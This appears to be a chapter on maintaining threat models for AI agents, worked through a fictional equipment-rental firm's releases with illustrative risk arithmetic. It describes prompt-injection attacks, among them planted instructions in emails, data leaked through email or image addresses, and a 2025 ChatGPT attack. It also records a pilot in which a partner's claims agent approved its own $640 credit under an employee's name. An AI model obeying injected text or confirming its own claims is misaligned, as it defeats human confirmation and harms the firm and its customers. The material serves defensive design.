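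A simple calculation shows how events and schedules work together. Suppose an assumption lapses at a random time and the firm reviews all its assumptions every T days. With no other way of noticing, the assumption stays wrong for T/2 days on average. If staff immediately recognise a share p of such lapses, the average becomes:

average days wrong = (1 − p) × T/2

With reviews every 90 days and no event reports, a lapse lasts 45 days on average. If staff recognise 80% of lapses immediately, the average falls to nine days. With scheduled reviews alone, the firm would have to hold one every 18 days to achieve the same average. However, the 20% of lapses that staff miss still last 45 days on average and can last up to 90.

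The formula assumes that every scheduled review finds every lapse, which is optimistic if reviewers only reread the document. They should start with the current accounts, logs and contracts, and look for whatever the document leaves out. The nightly checks reduce T to one day for assumptions that a program can test, so the quarterly meeting can concentrate on the others.

A reviewer can often recognise a neglected threat model without studying the system in detail:

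- It names a model or protocol version that the firm no longer uses.
- Some of the owners have left the company.
- Somebody renewed dozens of records on the same day without adding any evidence.
- Active credentials belong to parties that are not on the party list.
- The firm has had releases or incidents since the last edit, and nobody recorded why the model did not need to change.

None of these proves the firm is exposed, because an old document can still be correct. A recent date is not very reassuring if the document's evidence is old.

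### Evidence that updating reduces harm

Little direct evidence shows that regular updates prevent attacks. *The Battle for New York* by Stevens and colleagues (2018), one of the better field studies, measured the effect of introducing formal threat modelling at New York City's cyber defence agency, not of keeping a model up to date. Thirty days after their training, 20 of the 25 participants were still using threat modelling regularly at work. After 120 days, defences they designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts. The study covers a single organisation and doesn't establish how many of those attempts other defences would have stopped.

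The evidence that threat models and their assumptions become outdated is stronger than the evidence that scheduled reviews prevent harm. The hotel project found three wrong settings in a list that its own developers maintained, and MCP's revision made parts of a security paper obsolete less than seven months after its approval. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that isolation can fail even at companies with large security budgets. None of these cases shows that a quarterly review would have prevented harm, and the MAESTRO guide offers no data to support its review intervals.

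The case for updating therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on the effort involved. A nightly comparison of two lists takes so little effort that it is justified even if it rarely finds anything. A quarterly meeting of six people takes more and needs a stronger justification, and the firm can collect its own evidence on whether the meetings are worthwhile. When an assumption turns out to be false, the owner should record when it lapsed, when somebody noticed, and whether a change report, an automatic check, a scheduled review or an incident revealed it. If after a year the meetings have found nothing that the checks and reports missed, the firm could try holding them half as often. If incidents revealed most of the lapses, it should improve the checks before adding more meetings.

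## A worked revision: from staff only to partners and the public

The rental firm revises its threat model for each of its three releases. All figures for the firm illustrate the calculations and are not estimates for any real company.

| | Release 1: staff | Release 2: partners' software | Release 3: public form and partners' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties added | Clerks; customers whose emails they paste in; the courier; the model provider | Twelve partners; anyone whose text their software forwards | Anonymous senders; partners' agents; anyone whose text those agents read |
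| Assumption that changed | Starting point: whoever sets the task wants what the firm wants | "It does no harm that the agent can open every booking" | "The request itself is honest"; "a person confirms large refunds" |
| New adversaries | Author of a pasted email; dishonest clerk; also honest mistakes | Hostile partner; thief with its key; partner and courier together | Anonymous sender; author of text that hijacks a partner's agent |
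| Main controls | One booking changed per call; email only to the address on the booking | Each request bound to one partner; limits on quotes and unproven claims | A one-time code opens one booking; $200 refund cap; confirmation by passkey |
| Tests | Pasted emails with planted instructions; a badly worded bulk request | 3,960 cross-partner requests a night, none returning a row | 60 attack scenarios with 200 attempts each; an agent tries to confirm its own claim |
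| Decision | Ship | Ship once requests are bound | Restrict |

Each column lists only what that release adds, since the earlier parties and tests stay in place.

Published threat models for agents often use a different layout. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, draws five trust boundaries and sorts threats by the attacker's tactic, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. The tactics come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This layout makes it easy to check whether a known technique is missing, but it would not show the rental firm what partner A can do to partner B. The draft's ratings are also hard to reproduce. Credential theft and command execution both have medium likelihood and critical impact, yet the overall risk is "critical" for the first and "high" for the second. The rental firm therefore writes out the arithmetic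 behind its own ratings.

### Release 1: outside text and honest mistakes

Nobody outside the firm can call Release 1, but the agent still reads text that outsiders wrote. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) describes a similar agent for employees that reads customers' tickets, queries a database and emails replies. Companies usually review such an agent one tool at a time, so each tool has an owner, but often nobody is responsible for the whole chain from a customer's ticket to an outgoing email. The rental firm makes its head of customer service responsible for that chain. It also has the mail tool take the recipient's address from the booking, so text in a pasted email can't redirect a reply.

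A table of parties can miss harm that nobody intends. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for rating the risks of a particular agent system, starts from the assets that could be harmed and then works back to who or what could harm them. In one of its scenarios, a developer tells an agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the word "unpaid", so it also cancels paid bookings, and the payment system starts refunding them.

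The rental firm's clerks could easily type the same request, so the firm adds honest mistakes to the row of adversaries, although a mistake has no goal or budget. The booking tool changes one booking per call. To change many at once, a clerk uses an ordinary screen that shows how many bookings the change affects.

### Release 2: one credential for twelve partners

In the first design for release 2, the agent uses the same service credential as in release 1. The credential covers all twelve partners, who have 36,000 bookings between them. The two largest partners have 9,000 each and the other ten have 1,800 each. The server checks a partner's API key when a request arrives, but after that check the agent can open every partner's bookings.

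The firm then binds each request to one partner. Its gateway reads the partner's identity from the verified token, obtains a short-lived database credential for that partner alone, and starts the agent's session with that credential. Stevens's design similarly has a company backend that sets the user and the task before it calls the agent. The rental firm also removes the old credential from every machine the agent can use, since an agent that found it could bypass the new restriction.

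The reach of a hijacked session falls as follows:

| Partner whose session is hijacked | Reach before (illustrative) | Reach after | Other partners' bookings, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two largest | 36,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 → 0 |
| One of the ten smaller | 36,000 | 1,800 | 34,200 → 0 |

Average reach across the twelve partners falls to 3,000 bookings, a twelvefold reduction. This average understates the exposure because it gives every partner equal weight. If partners send requests in proportion to their bookings, half of all requests come from the two largest, and the average request can reach 5,400 bookings. The firm records 9,000 in its threat model because that is the most a single hijacked session can read. The partners will care more about the last column.

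The zeros depend on the software that separates the sessions. OpenClaw lists "mutually untrusted operators sharing one gateway host" as out of scope for vulnerability reports. If the rental firm let each partner configure its own copy of an OpenClaw agent on one shared gateway, it would rely on a separation that the project does not treat as a security boundary.

#### What a hostile partner can still do

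Binding does not stop a partner from misusing its own account. A smaller partner that makes about 150 bookings a month could claim that none of the machines arrived, ask for $180 back on each, and receive $27,000. The firm limits claims without a courier or tracker record to $1,000 per partner per month, so over the six months in the adversary entry the loss is at most $6,000. It pays these claims as credits on the partner's next invoice, which it can reverse if it discovers the fraud in time.

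The price list is harder to protect. With 400 machines and a year of dates, a full copy takes 146,000 quotes. At 5,000 requests a day, a partner could copy it in about 30 days. A limit of 200 quotes a day per account raises this to two years, by which time most of the prices will have changed. But twelve accounts used together could copy the list in 61 days, so the firm also watches the total across accounts.

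The partner can also reserve machines to keep them from a rival, or word a ticket so that a clerk misjudges it. The cancellation fee discourages the first, and the clerk's access to the original ticket makes the second harder. Because every partner has a contract and an account it wants to keep, the firm accepts the remaining risk and ships release 2.

### Release 3: one expected success a month

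The public form and the partners' agents bring in senders who may have neither. The firm assumes that it gets 20,000 requests a month, that 0.1% of them are hostile, and that 5% of the hostile ones succeed. A hostile request succeeds when the agent does something the firm would have refused had it known the facts.

expected successes = requests × hostile share × success rate = 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 1

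One expected success a month is an average, so some months may have none and others several. With 20 independent hostile requests in a month, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Over a year, at least one success is practically certain.

None of the three figures is solid, so the firm varies each by a factor of ten and leaves the other two alone:

| Figure varied (illustrative) | Ten times lower | Starting value | Ten times higher |
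|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Hostile share | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Expected successes in each case | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The three figures count equally in the calculation, but the firm knows some better than others. It can count and limit requests. It can test the success rate, but only against the attackers it hires. Before launch, it has almost no evidence about the hostile share.

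A success rate of 50% has a precedent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing. The attack was an ordinary-looking email about staff restructuring that told the assistant it was fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles. OpenAI adds that filters usually miss such attacks because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

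The hostile share and the success rate can also rise together, because an attacker who finds wording that works will send more of it. If both are ten times higher, the firm should expect 100 successes a month.

### Capping the damage

In the first draft of release 3, the refund tool can pay back the full price of a booking, which is $5,000 for a long excavator hire. The firm compares two improvements: a better model that lowers the attack success rate from 5% to 4%, and a server rule that caps automatic refunds at $200. It assumes that each successful attack costs the full amount allowed.

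| Design (illustrative) | Successes a month | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Better model, no cap | 0.8 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| $200 cap, same model | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| $200 cap, success rate of 50% | 10 | $200 | $2,000 |

Even if the attack success rate is ten times higher than assumed, the capped design loses half as much as the better model without a cap. To match the cap through resistance alone, the firm would have to cut the success rate from 5% to 0.2%. Changing from a weak model to one of the best might achieve that against some attackers, and it would prevent harms that no cap covers. But the firm would have to measure the rate again for every new model and kind of attack, while the cap stays the same.

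OpenAI recommends the same approach. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker. Callers will sometimes mislead or threaten the worker, so the employer uses ordinary software to limit how much each customer can get back.

Van hamme and colleagues reach a similar result for a customer who attacks through support email. In their example, a booking platform's agent reads customers' messages and can query the database. They rate likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high, and combine them into a score from 1 to 9. A hostile email that makes the agent send out other customers' records scores 9. Blocking network access for the agent's commands leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still leak data in two ways. It can send email, and its chat replies can include data in the address of an image that the chat program loads automatically. Restricting email recipients and removing web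 addresses from replies lowers the score to 3. The likelihood of a successful injection stays high throughout, since the agent has to read customers' emails.

These scores are based on expert judgement, as Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge. A three-step scale can't show a fall from 5% to 4%, but it can show the difference between losing $5,000 and losing $200 if the firm rates the first as high impact and the second as low.

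#### Where the cap needs help

A cap per customer fails when an anonymous sender can return under a new name. The firm therefore allows one automatic refund per booking and pays only the account that paid for the hire. It also limits automatic refunds through the form to a total of $7,000 a week. Honest small refunds come to about $5,600 a week, so they seldom reach the limit. An attacker could use up the limit to block honest customers, so claims go to a clerk once it is reached.

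Larger claims always go to a clerk. Reviewing 600 a month at five minutes each takes 50 hours, which costs $1,500 at $30 an hour. The cap saves $4,800 per successful attack, so it pays for itself if at least one attack succeeds about every three months. If hostile requests are a tenth as common as assumed, the cap costs more than it saves. The firm is keeping it for now because it doesn't know what share of requests are hostile, and because a single bad week without the cap could cost far more than the average loss.

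The one-time code opens only one booking, so a successful attack exposes one customer's details rather than 36,000 bookings. Nothing similar limits the harm from wrong safety advice, so the firm doesn't let the model give any. Instead, an ordinary program answers questions about fumes, lifting or electricity with text that the firm's engineers wrote.

### A partner's agent recorded as an employee

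Before opening release 3, the firm runs a pilot with two partners' agents. Partner A's claims agent works for Dana, the site manager, and presents a token that names her. The team that updates the party list sees Dana's name and gives the agent her row. The row lets her claim credits and confirm claims over $200 when the server prompts her.

A tester then plays an attacker who can write one document that the agent will read. The tester writes in it that a generator never arrived. The forbidden outcome is a credit over $200 that no person confirmed. After the test, the payment ledger shows a credit of $640, and the booking system's log shows "confirmed by Dana". Anyone who read only that log would mark the test passed.

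The authorization server's record also shows the chain of delegation. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, explains that OAuth's token exchange stores this chain in nested `act` fields. The token's subject is Dana, but its `act` field names the claims agent. The confirmation arrived over the agent's own connection at 2:14 in the morning, while Dana was asleep, 0.4 seconds after the server requested it. The agent had made the claim and then approved it. Zhu and colleagues' model treats these as separate roles, even when one agent holds both.

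Baig and colleagues had a similar problem in their hotel experiment. Some agents called the tool server with a neighbouring trial's session file, and the log recorded those calls under the neighbouring trial. As a result, one Claude trial seemed to have obeyed an injected instruction, although another agent had caused the leak. The researchers found these cases by comparing timestamps, because each trial's own calls fell within a few minutes of one another.

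The firm corrects every part of the threat model that relied on the mistake:

| Part of the record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Party list | The agent shares Dana's row | The agent has its own row and acts for a named employee |
| Right to instruct | Claim and confirm credits | Claim credits; a person confirms on the firm's page with a passkey |
| Assumption | A token that names an employee means the employee is present | The token shows only whose authority the agent is using |
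| Adversary entry | Dishonest employee | Also anyone who can write text the agent reads |
| Log | Subject of the token | Subject, acting party, and how the confirmation arrived |
| Test | Large credits show a confirmation | The agent tries to confirm its own claim, and the server refuses |

The firm keeps the old entries in the file, with the date and the reason for the change, so the next reviewer can see why the agent has a separate row. It also searches the pilot's log for other confirmations that arrived within a second of the question and asks the two partners to check them.

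Logging the `act` field identifies the agent but, as *Bounded Agents* points out, does not narrow its authority. A related field, `may_act`, can limit who may act for whom, and the firm asks partners to use it so that only a registered agent can act for Dana. Neither field helps if the agent logs in with Dana's password, because the token then looks exactly like hers. The passkey protects against this when the credit is large. Otherwise, the firm relies on a contract term that requires partners to register their agents, which some partners will probably break without noticing.

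### The decision on release 3

The firm opens release 3 with restrictions rather than shipping it as drafted or delaying it. Shipping the draft would make it possible for anonymous senders to obtain $5,000 refunds. A delay would allow more tests, but the firm can learn the hostile share only from real traffic.

For the first three months, the form is open to customers of two of the firm's twenty depots, who send about 2,000 requests a month. The $200 cap applies, and the weekly total is limited to $700, a tenth of the amount planned for full volume. Partners' agents may look up bookings and make claims but can't confirm anything. A partner whose tokens don't identify the acting party has to wait for access.

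The trial has to last longer than a month. If 0.1% of requests are hostile, a month's 2,000 requests will contain two on average, but have a 14% chance of containing none. Over three months, that chance falls to about one in 400. The firm treats the trial's figure as a lower estimate, because staff may not recognise every hostile request and a small trial may attract fewer attackers than a full launch.

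At this volume, the expected loss from false refunds is $20 a month. The finance team compares refunds with tracker and inspection records every week, so an attacker who defeats every control except the caps can take at most $700 before the first comparison. The operations director accepts this risk in writing. The sales director accepts the risk of up to $6,000 in false claims from any one partner, because the sales team chose the partners and can end their contracts. The head of customer service accepts that the agent will sometimes send misleading replies about matters other than safety.

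The managing director accepts the remaining risk that a successful attack exposes one customer's booking. The director can accept this risk less fully than the others, because the harm would fall mostly on the customer, who has not agreed to it. The firm therefore tells customers on the form that an AI agent will read their message, lets them choose a clerk instead, and promises to tell anyone affected within a day.

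All four acceptances expire after three months, or earlier if the firm changes the model or adds a tool. The operations director also sets a stopping rule: after two confirmed false refunds in one week, automatic refunds stop until someone has reviewed the assumptions. At the expected rate of one success in ten months, chance alone would produce such a week less than once in 3,000 weeks, so it would more likely mean that an attacker had found something that works.
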